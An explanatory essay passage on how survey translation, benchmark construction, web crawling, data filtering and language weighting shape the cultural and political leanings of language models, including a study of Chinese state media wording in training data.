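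A common check is *back-translation*, in which a second translator puts the question back into the original language and researchers compare the two versions. It catches plain mistakes, but "freedom" can become *svoboda* and return as "freedom" with no sign that anything has changed. Researchers therefore also look for problems in the answers. A set of questions has *measurement invariance* if people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers on average, whatever their country or language. The standard test assumes that each answer has this form:

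answer = starting level + weight × underlying attitude + error

The weight is how strongly the answer depends on the attitude, and the starting level is the expected answer when the attitude is at zero on its scale. Researchers fit the formula to several countries at once and add one requirement at a time. First, the same questions must reflect the same attitude in every country. Next, the weights must be equal across countries, which researchers need in order to compare how the attitude relates to, say, education. To compare countries' averages, they must also require equal starting levels. If a requirement makes the formula fit the answers much worse, invariance fails at that step.

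Suppose two countries have identical attitudes to divorce, but the word for "justifiable" is more approving in one language than in the other. People may be slower to apply the stronger word, and so answer one point lower on a ten-point scale. This lowers the starting level, and the country looks more conservative than it is. Weights can also differ. Willingness to sign a petition may reveal a good deal about a person's values where signing is safe, but less where the police collect the names, because there it may mostly reflect courage.

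Poor translation is only one reason a test can fail. LCSR (2015), a Russian laboratory for comparative social research, also lists differences in sampling, interviewing, response style and pressure to give socially acceptable answers. In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov tested an index that the political scientist Christian Welzel developed from Inglehart's self-expression values, and found that its scale is not comparable across cultural regions and countries. One part of the index, on personal choices such as divorce and abortion, passed a more lenient test.

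Welzel, vice-president of the World Values Survey Association, calls the standard test a false obsession in the title of his talk in the European Values Study's *Measurement Equivalence?*. He argues that an index can be a sum of parts that researchers choose, as a cost-of-living index combines rent and food, and that the parts need not move together in the same way everywhere. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of his key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. Even if Welzel is right about sums of parts, mistranslation can still distort an index, just as a cost-of-living index would mislead if "rent" included heating in one country and not in another. The dispute also affects AI research, because studies that place models on the cultural map rely on the same questions and translations.

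### Moral judgment in a foreign language

Even a perfect translation may affect readers differently if they learned its language late. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, randomly assigned 317 people in four countries to read the footbridge dilemma in their native language or a foreign one. In the dilemma, the only way to stop a train from killing five people is to push a heavy man into its path. In the native language, 20% chose to push him, compared with 33% in the foreign language. The gap was largest in a group of only 18 people in Israel, but without them the figures were still 21% and 31%.

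In a second experiment with 725 students, the gap grew to 18% in the native language against 44% in the foreign one. The students also considered a version in which they could pull a switch to divert the train, killing one man instead of five. In that version, 81% chose to pull the switch in their native language and 80% in the foreign one. If the foreign language had made people answer at random, the foreign-language share should have fallen towards half.

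The second experiment also tested whether the values associated with a language were responsible. Some students were native Spanish speakers with English as their foreign language, and the others were the reverse:

| Native language | Chose to push, reading Spanish | Chose to push, reading English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 19% | 47% |
| English | 40% | 18% |

The effect depended on whether the language was foreign to the speaker. If Spanish itself had evoked more collectivist values, it should have pushed both groups the same way. Costa and colleagues attribute the effect to weaker emotion in a foreign language. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, replicated the footbridge result but explain it differently. In their data, the foreign language reduced emotion in both dilemmas but changed judgments in only one. They propose that people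 have less access to social and moral norms in a foreign language, presumably because they learned those norms in their native one.

Later research has made the effect look smaller and less reliable. Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making depends on language*, combined 91 experiments with 13,886 participants, mostly on moral dilemmas but some on risky choices. The pooled odds ratio was 1.34, which implies that if 20% of people would push the man in their native language, about 25% would in a foreign one. The researchers expect 95% of similar future studies to find odds ratios between 0.29 and 6.11, a range that includes no effect and a reversed effect. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a later review, cites a meta-analysis that found only a very small effect, and only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim.

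Proficiency may explain some of the inconsistency. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024), a review of 57 experiments, found the effect in nearly 85% of tests of direct-contact dilemmas among people of intermediate proficiency, but no consistent pattern among highly proficient speakers. *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* (Kirova, Tang and Conway, 2023) also concludes that proficiency and comprehension matter, based on Russian speakers reading English. But *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) found no effect on moral decisions in two preregistered studies. In the first study, people reading in the foreign language took longer, felt less sure and changed their answers more often.

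The effect on people's decisions is therefore real in some settings but probably modest. A language model has no native language, but unequal practice in English and Swahili could make its moral answers differ between the two, even if its training texts in both languages expressed the same values. One way to separate the effects of practice and values would be to compare models trained mainly on different languages, as Costa and colleagues compared students in their crossed experiment.

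### Translated tests and training examples

Developers largely use translated English tests to measure how well models work in other languages. The best known is MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had people review 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject. The reviewers judged that 792 (28%) required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the culture labels on these questions, 86.5% were Western and 4% were South Asian, the next largest group. Of the region labels, 84.9% were for North America or Europe.

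Most of these questions test knowledge rather than values. Over half of the 792 needed only geographical knowledge, and about 355 (12% of all the questions reviewed) needed cultural knowledge. But one subject, Moral Scenarios, tests values directly, with instructions to judge what is wrong by "moral standards in the US". A Hindi translation can render every word correctly and still test a model's knowledge of American morality. A developer who trains a model to score well on the translated test may then mistake better knowledge of American norms for better Hindi.

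The choice of questions also affects how models rank. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language on the full reviewed set and again on parts of it. An average of 3.4 models changed rank on the questions that needed no cultural or regional knowledge, compared with 5.7 on those that did. The second group also had far more humanities questions, so culture is not the only possible reason for the difference. Translation quality is a separate problem. People edited 36.9% of the machine-translated questions they checked. Machine translation often produces *translationese*, wording that is grammatical but shows traces of the source language.

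*MuBench* (2025), a test in 61 languages, removed every question that OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled as culturally sensitive, on the grounds that the English originals assume a model will answer from a Western background. Human experts flagged far fewer questions than GPT-4o did, though they were much more likely to flag a question GPT-4o had flagged than one it hadn't. Removing these questions makes scores in different languages fairer to compare, but the remaining test is a poor measure of whether a model understands the cultures whose languages it uses.

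Translation has similar effects on the example answers developers use in post-training. Suppose an English example advises a new graduate to negotiate her salary, move to the city she likes best and tell her parents once she has decided. The Korean translation can be fluent and use the correct polite endings but still assume that the choice is hers alone. A model trained on thousands of such examples would learn Korean grammar along with an American view of careers and families. Editing the Korean for fluency would leave this view in place, because nothing in the wording is wrong.

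Even when a scenario is translated accurately, readers from different cultures can infer different emotions from it. In *Tears or Cheers?*, a test of emotional understanding, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.5 to translate short English scenarios into six other languages and had native speakers check the translations. At least five native speakers of each language then chose which of 14 emotions the person in each scenario would feel. A scene with white lanterns, for example, tends to suggest mourning to East Asians, who associate them with funerals, while others may find it peaceful or even festive.

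Dai and colleagues chose scenarios likely to divide cultures, so their test cannot measure how common such differences are. Some disagreement between small groups of annotators is also due to chance. But the task was hard for all 17 models they tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the native speakers' choice in 47% of the text-only cases. Prompting a model in the culture's own language did not always help. On the scenarios with pictures, Google's Gemma 3 matched Japanese annotators 30% of the time when prompted in Japanese and 44% when prompted in English.

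### What explanation can restore

Translators can reply that they can convey all of these meanings by adding explanation, such as a footnote saying that *inshallah* was a refusal here or a note that *xiao* includes caring for parents in old age. Wierzbicka successfully explains *svoboda* to English readers, though at length, which suggests that its meaning can be expressed outside Russian. Li and colleagues also found that their dilemmas kept their moral content in translation, as far as they could measure it, even though the model's verdicts changed. The objection to direct translation therefore does not apply to translation in general.

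However, explanation changes how readers encounter a value by stating what the original left unstated. People who grow up with *xiao* may never think of it as a claim that needs defending, but someone who reads a definition can immediately disagree with it. Explanations also reflect the views of whoever writes them. If English accounts of *svoboda* keep repeating old ideas about the boundless Russian soul, a model may learn the stereotype better than the word's meaning.

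Language models learn from how often people say things, so the most important loss for them is probably the number of examples. A footnote can define *xiao*, but it cannot supply the millions of ordinary sentences in which Chinese speakers praise it, use it to win arguments, joke about it or complain that their parents expect too much.

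## Whose values the training text records

A sentence enters a model's training data only if someone with internet access publishes it, a crawler copies it, and it passes the developer's filters. The developer then decides how much weight to give its source and language. Every step leaves some people out, and some groups are left out far more often than others.

### Who goes online and who publishes

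The World Values Survey tries to sample everyone living in a country, but a corpus contains only text by people who could write publicly and chose to. Johnson and colleagues collected figures on internet access from 2021 and earlier, around the time of GPT-3. About 29% of people in Africa were online, compared with 97% in Northern Europe. In Africa, 37% of men but only 20% of women used the internet. In the United States, 86% of people earning under $30,000 a year were online, compared with over 98% of those earning over $50,000. Access has grown since then, but corpora still contain a great deal of text from those years.

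Most people online write mainly private messages, which crawlers cannot read. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.3 million English-language websites that have a page describing their owner. About three quarters belonged to organisations, so much of this text expresses the values that firms, charities and schools want to project. Artists, designers and writers were especially common among the individual owners.

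The sources developers prize most come from even narrower groups. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) points out that a fairly small number of editors write most of Wikipedia, and that editors are less likely to come from rural areas. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In an open copy of that collection, 1% of web domains supply 75% of the documents, and the most common domains are British and American news sites such as the BBC and *The New York Times*.

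If wealthier and more educated groups within a country also tend to hold more secular, self-expressive values, the written record probably makes most countries look less traditional than their people are.

### What crawlers copy

Crawlers are programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. The best-known collection of these pages comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that releases a new crawl about once a month. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. It also cites a Mozilla Foundation study, according to which at least 64% of 47 large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

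No crawl covers the whole web, so the crawler needs a rule for what to visit first. Common Crawl relies partly on *harmonic centrality*, which is high for sites that the rest of the web can reach in few clicks:

centrality of a site = sum, over all other sites, of 1 ÷ (number of links needed to get from there to here)

A site gets 1,000 points from 1,000 other sites that link to it directly, but it would get only 250 if those sites could reach it only by following four links. The site of a village association that nobody links to therefore ranks far down the list. A popular site may also rank low if it belongs to a language community whose members link mostly to each other.

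Common Crawl's crawler also leaves out pages whose publishers ask it not to copy them, and it cannot reach posts behind a login, such as those in private Facebook groups. Common Crawl limits the load it puts on any one server, and it reports that the highest-ranked domains therefore tend to have fewer pages in the crawl than their importance would suggest.

### Language shares

GPT-3's training text is the usual historical example of a lopsided corpus. Over 93% of it was in English, followed by French (1.8%), German (1.5%), Spanish (0.8%) and Italian (0.6%). At about that time, according to Johnson and colleagues, 1.35 billion people spoke English, 1.12 billion Mandarin and 600 million Hindi, yet neither Mandarin nor Hindi had more training text than Italian. English accounted for only about 45% of the web in 2021, which suggests that much of the imbalance arose after the crawl, when OpenAI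 filtered the pages and added books and the English Wikipedia.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' proficiency in 30 languages, gives more recent figures for the crawl itself. The table compares them with estimates for the whole web from *WWW State of Multilingualism* by OBDILCI, an observatory that tracks languages online.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Common Crawl, March 2026 | Whole web, OBDILCI estimate |
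|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.1% | 20.1% |
| German | 135 | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 5.0% | 19.0% |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 3.7% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 0.76% |

The two columns differ widely. English's share of the crawl is about twice OBDILCI's figure for the whole web, while Chinese's share is only about a quarter of OBDILCI's figure. Some of OBDILCI's figures are estimates rather than measurements, and other counts differ from both columns. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) gives English nearly half of all web addresses. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) notes that Common Crawl's own statistics describe what the crawler collected, not the web it sampled. The crawl matters more than the web for language models because developers train on the crawl.

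Tamil and Basque each make up 0.049% of the crawl, though Tamil has about 85 million speakers and Basque about 750,000. Part of this mismatch may be an error, since the software that identifies languages probably misses many pages in non-Latin scripts. That can't explain Tagalog's low share, because Tagalog uses the Latin alphabet. Burkert and colleagues point instead to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. Many Filipinos' views may therefore enter a corpus in English and not count toward Tagalog's share.

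### What quality filters keep

Raw web crawls are full of spam, menus and pornography, so developers filter them heavily. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the steps behind FineWeb, a large open corpus of English web text. FineWeb's developers extracted the text from each page, blocked adult sites, and kept only pages that a classifier scored 0.65 or higher for English. They then removed repetitive and near-duplicate pages and applied other rules of thumb about quality.

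To filter GPT-3's training text, OpenAI also used a classifier that scored pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher.

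The average score rose by one percentage point with each doubling of local home values, each 17-point increase in the share of local adults with college degrees, or each 14-point increase in the share of the county's population living in urban areas. Together, these estimates imply that a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in a fully rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. But the school and area characteristics in the model explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers.

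Subject and style made a larger difference. Among opinion pieces, those wholly about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored five points lower than similar pieces that didn't. People tend to use the first and second person when they give advice, complain about their relatives and defend their choices, so a filter like this one probably removes some of the richest evidence about values. The filter didn't select for accuracy either, since reliable and unreliable news outlets got similar scores.

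The school newspapers were all American, but Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on websites from around the world, which they located by the places that owners mentioned in their descriptions. One set of rules, from Google DeepMind's model Gopher, removed 31% of the pages from Eastern Asia and 30% from Southern Asia, compared with 26% from Northern America. Differences between occupations were much larger. The same rules removed 16% of counsellors' pages and 42% of jewellery designers'. For most regions, then, a site's subject affects its chance of removal under these rules more than its origin does.

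Language detection can remove a larger share of the text from some countries than from others. Lucy and colleagues found that filters can drop English text from places where English is not the main language, because they are designed as if each page had only one language. An Indian blog post that switches between English and Hindi might fail a strict test. Google's C4 corpus required a score of 0.99 for English on one detector, while Meta's LLaMA required 0.50 on another. Lucy and colleagues started from pages that had already scored above 0.50, so their figures leave out the most mixed pages.

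A newer kind of filter selects for educational value. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes one used to create the FineWeb-Edu dataset. Meta's Llama 3 rated the educational value of sample pages, with instructions to focus on school-level knowledge, and a smaller program learned to imitate the ratings. Only 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words) passed, less than 9%. Models trained on the filtered text did markedly better on tests such as MMLU. Because many MMLU questions depend on Western knowledge, developers who choose filters by MMLU scores may unintentionally favor Western material.

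### How developers weight sources and languages

Developers give some sources more weight than others in training. According to Common Crawl, its filtered pages made up over 80% of the tokens available for GPT-3 but only 60% of the training mix. On average, a token from the books, Wikipedia articles or Reddit-linked pages therefore appeared in training more than two and a half times as often as one from the crawled pages. The sources given extra weight have some of the narrowest groups of authors.

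Languages can get extra weight in a similar way. A common method makes each language's share of the training mix proportional to

(amount of text in the language)^α

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer picks. Suppose a corpus has 99 English pages for every Tamil one. With α = 1 the model sees Tamil 1% of the time, and with α = 0.5 it sees Tamil about 9% of the time. The extra Tamil comes from showing the same pages about nine times as often. The model gets more practice in Tamil, but it hears from no more Tamil speakers.

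Open multilingual corpora now cover far more languages than GPT-3's did. *DCAD-2000* (2025) presents one with 2,282 languages, though only 155 have a medium or large amount of text. It notes that fixed filtering thresholds work unevenly across languages, because features such as the average number of words per document vary. A minimum word count, for example, would remove more pages in a language that expresses a whole phrase in one long word. FineWeb-2, another open corpus, adjusts its thresholds for more than 1,000 languages.

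The leading developers disclose much less. OpenAI published the share of each language in GPT-3's training data but did not say where the books in that data came from. Lucy and colleagues, referring to OpenAI, observe that by 2023 some descriptions of data selection were too vague to replicate or missing altogether. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes the training data of Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 as non-public, although both companies release the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to publish a full breakdown by language for their current models. Outsiders can measure what Common Crawl contains, but without these disclosures they have to guess how much of it was used to train a given model.

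### Text that a language's speakers did not write

A language's share of Common Crawl is a good guide to how well models translate it. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of that share. The share is a much poorer guide to how far the speakers' values reach the model, because other people or machines may have produced the text in that language.

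In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024; not the Thompson who compared word meanings) used web crawls from 2017 to 2020 to find 6.4 billion sentences, in 90 languages, that appeared online in more than one language. Of these, 57.1% existed in three or more languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse the translations were, which suggests that machines had produced them. In the ten languages with the least text, a translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. They conclude that machine translation accounts for a large fraction of all web text in the smaller languages they could study.

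What gets translated matters even more for values. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences that existed in two languages, but 40.1% of those that existed in eight or more. When the researchers looked up 100 of these widely translated opinions, most came from low-quality articles on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work or deciding to be happy, apparently written in English to earn advertising money. The advice to decide to be happy rests on the assumption that happiness is up to the individual, and even a clumsy translation would preserve that assumption.

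The sample of 100 is small, and the crawls predate ChatGPT. Articles have since become easy to generate directly in many languages. Such text may contain fewer translation errors, but its values come at least partly from what the generating model learned.

People also write in languages that are not their own. In 2020, a Reddit user revealed that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia. For many small languages, one of the longest texts available is a Bible that missionaries helped translate. A government can also produce much of the text in a language, especially where it controls the press.

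### Six Arabic corpora

Arabic has enough text of different kinds for a direct comparison. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) collected 20,368 Arabic terms for people, foods, drinks, places and similar things, each associated with either Arab or Western culture. They also took sentences from Twitter that refer to an Arab setting and blanked out one term in each. In one, the writer boasts of their Arab cooking and says they made ____ today.

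For each of six corpora, they trained a very simple model that only counts sequences of up to four words, so that its predictions would closely reflect the text. They then paired Arab terms with Western ones and calculated:

Western score = pairs in which the Western term is more probable ÷ all pairs

Because the sentences call for an Arab term, a corpus in which writers nearly always used one would score close to 0. Arabic Wikipedia had the highest Western score, followed by international news and then web crawl. Local news and tweets had the lowest scores. Naous and colleagues attribute Wikipedia's score to its many Arabic articles on Western subjects. The places they extracted from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, show how this can happen. Of these roughly 12,000 places with Arabic names, about 9,500 were in North America and only about 1,000 were in the Arab world.

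Tweets may have had an advantage, since the test sentences also came from Twitter. The test also measures which culture's people and things a text mentions, which is not the same as the values it expresses. An Arabic article on a town in Texas may express no view about family or freedom, and an Arab columnist may write about the West to criticise it. Still, the ranking matters because developers often give Wikipedia extra weight for its quality. In Arabic, that would favour the most Western-centred of the six sources.

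### Language, country and viewpoint

English's share of the training text includes text from Nigeria, India and the United States. The United States has about 300 million English speakers, India perhaps 270 million and Nigeria perhaps 125 million, though the last two figures depend on how well a person has to speak English to be counted. If people published in proportion to these numbers, Indian English would be nearly as common online as American English. But among the websites in *AboutMe*, the United States came first, Britain second and India third, and Nigeria was not in the top ten.

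Nobody can measure each country's share of a web crawl very precisely. Common Crawl reports that about 55% of the web addresses in a 2025 crawl used general endings such as .com, and that it cannot assign .com or .net to a region. A Nigerian business with a .com address looks the same in these statistics as one in Ohio.

Even if developers know which country a text comes from, they can infer little about the writer's viewpoint. A bank, a Pentecostal pastor and a feminist blogger in Lagos all write Nigerian English. Indians who publish in English are probably more urban and better educated than most Indians, so a developer could double the amount of Indian English in the training data without adding much writing by villagers.

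Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 English pages on arranged marriage, 600 by Americans, 300 by Indians and 100 by Nigerians. If 10% of the American pages, 60% of the Indian pages and 40% of the Nigerian pages are favorable, then 28% of all the pages are favorable. If the developer adds 300 more Indian pages, also in English, India's share of the corpus rises from 30% to 46%. If the new pages come from matchmaking sites and are all favorable, the favorable share rises to 45%. If they come from young bloggers in Mumbai and only 10% are favorable, it falls to 24%.

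## How pretraining turns text into value leanings

Pretraining turns the mix of opinions in a corpus into a lean in a model's answers. The arithmetic is simple for one question and two cultures, and several experiments have tested how closely real models match it.

### Next-token prediction

Pretraining makes the tokens that actually came next more probable by reducing the model's average *loss* over the whole corpus. The loss for each token is:

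loss = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

A model minimises its average loss by matching the frequencies in the text. Suppose writers complete "Between freedom and security, I would choose" with "freedom" 66% of the time and "security" 34% of the time. A model that gave "freedom" a probability of 90% would have an average loss of 0.85, because the loss would be large whenever a writer chose "security". At 50%, the average would be 0.69. The lowest possible average, 0.64, comes at 66%.

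### Two cultures in one corpus

The 66% may itself be a blend of different cultures. The rules of probability allow it to be split up:

p(y | x) = sum over cultures c of p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next word, and c is the writer's culture. The first factor is the chance that a text beginning with x comes from culture c. The second is how often writers from that culture continue x with y.

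As an invented example, suppose culture A supplies 90% of the relevant text and favours "freedom" 70% of the time, while culture B supplies 10% and favours it 30% of the time. A cue in the text, such as a place name or an idiom, can change the balance between them:

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of "freedom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% |
| Cue pointing to B | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38% |

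The cue must be 36 times as common in B's text as in A's to raise B's weight from 10% to 80%. A slang word that only one community uses might be enough, but a spelling that several countries share would not be.

Training rewards a model for using such cues. A model that could always tell the two cultures apart would reduce its average loss on this sentence from 0.641 to 0.611. If B supplied only 1% of the text, the reduction would be about a ninth as large. Training therefore does much less to teach a model how a culture with little text differs from one with a lot.

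The answers also depend on how a program picks words from the model's probabilities. When there is no cue, a program that draws at random according to the probabilities picks "freedom" 66% of the time, while one that always takes the likelier word picks it every time. Many programs have a setting called *temperature* that allows results between these extremes. At a temperature of 0.5, the program would pick "freedom" 79% of the time. A view found in a third of the text can therefore disappear from the answers, even though the model still gives it a probability of 34%.

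The formula holds exactly for a corpus but only roughly for a model. A model uses the same parameters for every culture, so training on A's text can alter its predictions about B. If B's text were so scarce that the model learned 50% for B instead of 30%, the same cue would give "freedom" 54%, and it would still come first.

The categories are also too neat, since people can belong to several cultures, and members of the same culture can disagree. A cue such as "in Japan" can mislead too. Foreigners write much of the English text that contains those words, so the cue may lead a model toward outsiders' ideas of Japan. Post-training changes the probabilities again before most people use the model.

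### Chinese state media as a causal test

The strongest evidence that training text causes a model's leanings comes from politics. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether governments that control their national media also influence models built in other countries. Five of their six studies concern China. They gathered two kinds of text that the Chinese state coordinates: about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

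They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for documents containing long stretches of the same state wording. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total, compared with 0.04% that came from Chinese Wikipedia's site. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Most matching documents contained passages of state wording rather than full copies. Just 12% came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of the matches.

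Outsiders cannot search the training data of commercial models this way. Waight and colleagues therefore gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word. They did so at least as often as with phrases typical of the rest of the Chinese web. The state phrases had more possible endings in CulturaX than the other phrases, so they weren't easier to guess.

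These two studies show that state wording is in the data. To test its effect on a model, the researchers further pretrained Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. One version received up to 64,000 scripted news articles. A second received unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the first set by topic, year and length. A third received Chinese web text after the researchers had removed documents that resembled state media. All three versions, and a baseline model with no extra Chinese text, then went through the same short post-training, mostly in English. GPT-4o judged which of two answers was more favourable to China's government for 144 questions asked in Chinese.

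After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model beat the baseline in nearly 80% of comparisons. All three kinds of text made answers more favourable, but the scripted news did so most. The researchers illustrate the difference with the question "Is China an autocracy?", which they put to each version after 64,000 documents:

| Extra training text | Answer (summarised from a translation) |
|---|---|
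| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Other Chinese web text | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy that reflects "people's democracy" |

Language and subject cannot easily explain why the scripted articles had more effect than the other news, because both kinds came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects in the same years. But the topic categories were broad, so some differences in subject may remain.

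The size of the effect is harder to judge, because an 80% win rate counts a slightly warmer answer the same as a complete reversal. Separate ratings of each answer did point in the same direction. The model was also trained on the Chinese articles last, and later documents tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. Developers of commercial models instead mix such articles with a vast amount of other text. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions. Translating the post-training examples into Chinese weakened the effect, so post-training can partly offset what a model learned from the corpus.

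### Commercial models in Chinese and English

If Chinese state media influence them, commercial models should answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, translated each pair of answers into a single language, and asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they picked it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

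Using models as judges, they found the same pattern in other systems, with wider gaps in the larger ones:

| Model | Share of pairs in which the Chinese answer was more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. The gap on China appeared again with about 950 real user questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Most came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the rest from two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

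The gap between languages isn't proof of state media's influence, since ordinary Chinese writers may simply think better of their government than people writing in English do. The Llama experiment is consistent with this, since even Chinese web text without recognisable state wording made answers somewhat more favourable. But censorship removes criticism from that text too, so it doesn't reliably show what people in China think.

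The sixth study extended beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. For each country, the researchers asked roughly 134 questions on its leaders, its institutions and the country itself, in both the national language and English. Where the press was least free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than those in English. Where it was freest, there was little difference, or the national-language answers were more critical. The pattern was specific to questions about the country concerned, so it was not explained by some languages producing more favourable answers in general. It also largely held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison.

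This is still a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways. A free press also produces more criticism of the government, which could explain part of the pattern even if state propaganda had no effect.

By the time the paper appeared, companies had retired most of the models in it. The researchers repeated the main tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their article on the political science website Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, describes the same relationship with press freedom in GPT-5.5. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion website, newer and larger models completed more of the state phrases from memory. The researchers scored these completions with a looser rule than in the original study, but they applied it to the old models as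 well.

*Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site, excludes questions that a model refused to answer. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so DeepSeek's results cover a narrower set. *Cross-Model Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro favours China in both languages, so the gap between them is small. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a model is even-handed.

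### From political attitudes to values

The Llama experiment transferred a political attitude. A good opinion of China's legislature is not a cultural value in the way family loyalty is, and a script from the central government may not reflect what Chinese people care about. The experiment supports the thesis about training data by showing that a few thousand documents can be enough to give a model a point of view, but it does not measure how much of a people's values a model picks up from text.

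The same process can happen outside politics, because next-token prediction isn't specific to political text. Waight and colleagues also ran a small study of public-health messages about vaccination schedules in dozens of countries, and concluded that institutions other than state media can influence models. They expect an institution to have the most influence if it produces a lot of text on a subject and phrases its main ideas consistently. They also expect more influence if it writes in a language that is scarce in training data and little used in other countries.

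People often don't phrase their everyday values consistently. Parents writing about raising children, for example, use many different words and often disagree with each other, whereas a government ministry repeats the same phrases. A model could therefore learn a government's official position more easily than the values of the people it governs. This would be a particular problem in languages where the government publishes much of the available text.

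### Tracing answers back to documents

Researchers can also start from a model's answers and look for the text behind them. This requires a model whose training data is public, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo-7B's answers about food and clothing. (This is not the Li who studied the paternity dispute.) For each of 110 cultures, they had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat", 300 times per topic.

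They then searched the training data for each food or garment the model had named. They counted a document as evidence linking miso soup to Japan, for example, if it mentioned both close together and was mainly about Japan. They called a link memorised if the share of such documents was unusually high for one culture compared with the others.

The model had memorised links to cultures for 46% of the 2,370 foods and 26% of the 1,002 garments, but on average the memorised items made up only about 4% of its food responses and under 1% of its clothing responses. Most responses were generic items such as chicken or jeans, which it produced for more than half of the cultures. Nearly all the generic garments appeared in the training data at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones.

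The model tended to memorise more items for cultures that were mentioned in more documents (the correlation was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing). It had memorised no clothing for 65 of the 110 cultures. It also wrongly linked some cultures to items from others, such as South Koreans to kimonos, and these items tended to come from cultures mentioned in more documents.

These results suggest that naming a culture in the prompt may not stop a model from favoring common words. A generic answer isn't necessarily wrong, since Japanese people do eat chicken. With values, a model might similarly give everyone the same agreeable advice, such as "communicate openly", and seldom mention the duties that one community takes seriously. Li and colleagues did not test this, and their findings come from one small early-2024 model.

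Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) examine values more directly in *One Model, Many Morals* by tracing OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral dilemmas. They used OLMoTrace, a tool that finds word sequences in a response that also occur in the training data. In more than 26,000 English responses, only about 3% of the tokens belonged to such matches, and the share was similarly low in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The model was evidently not copying moral verdicts word for word from its training data.

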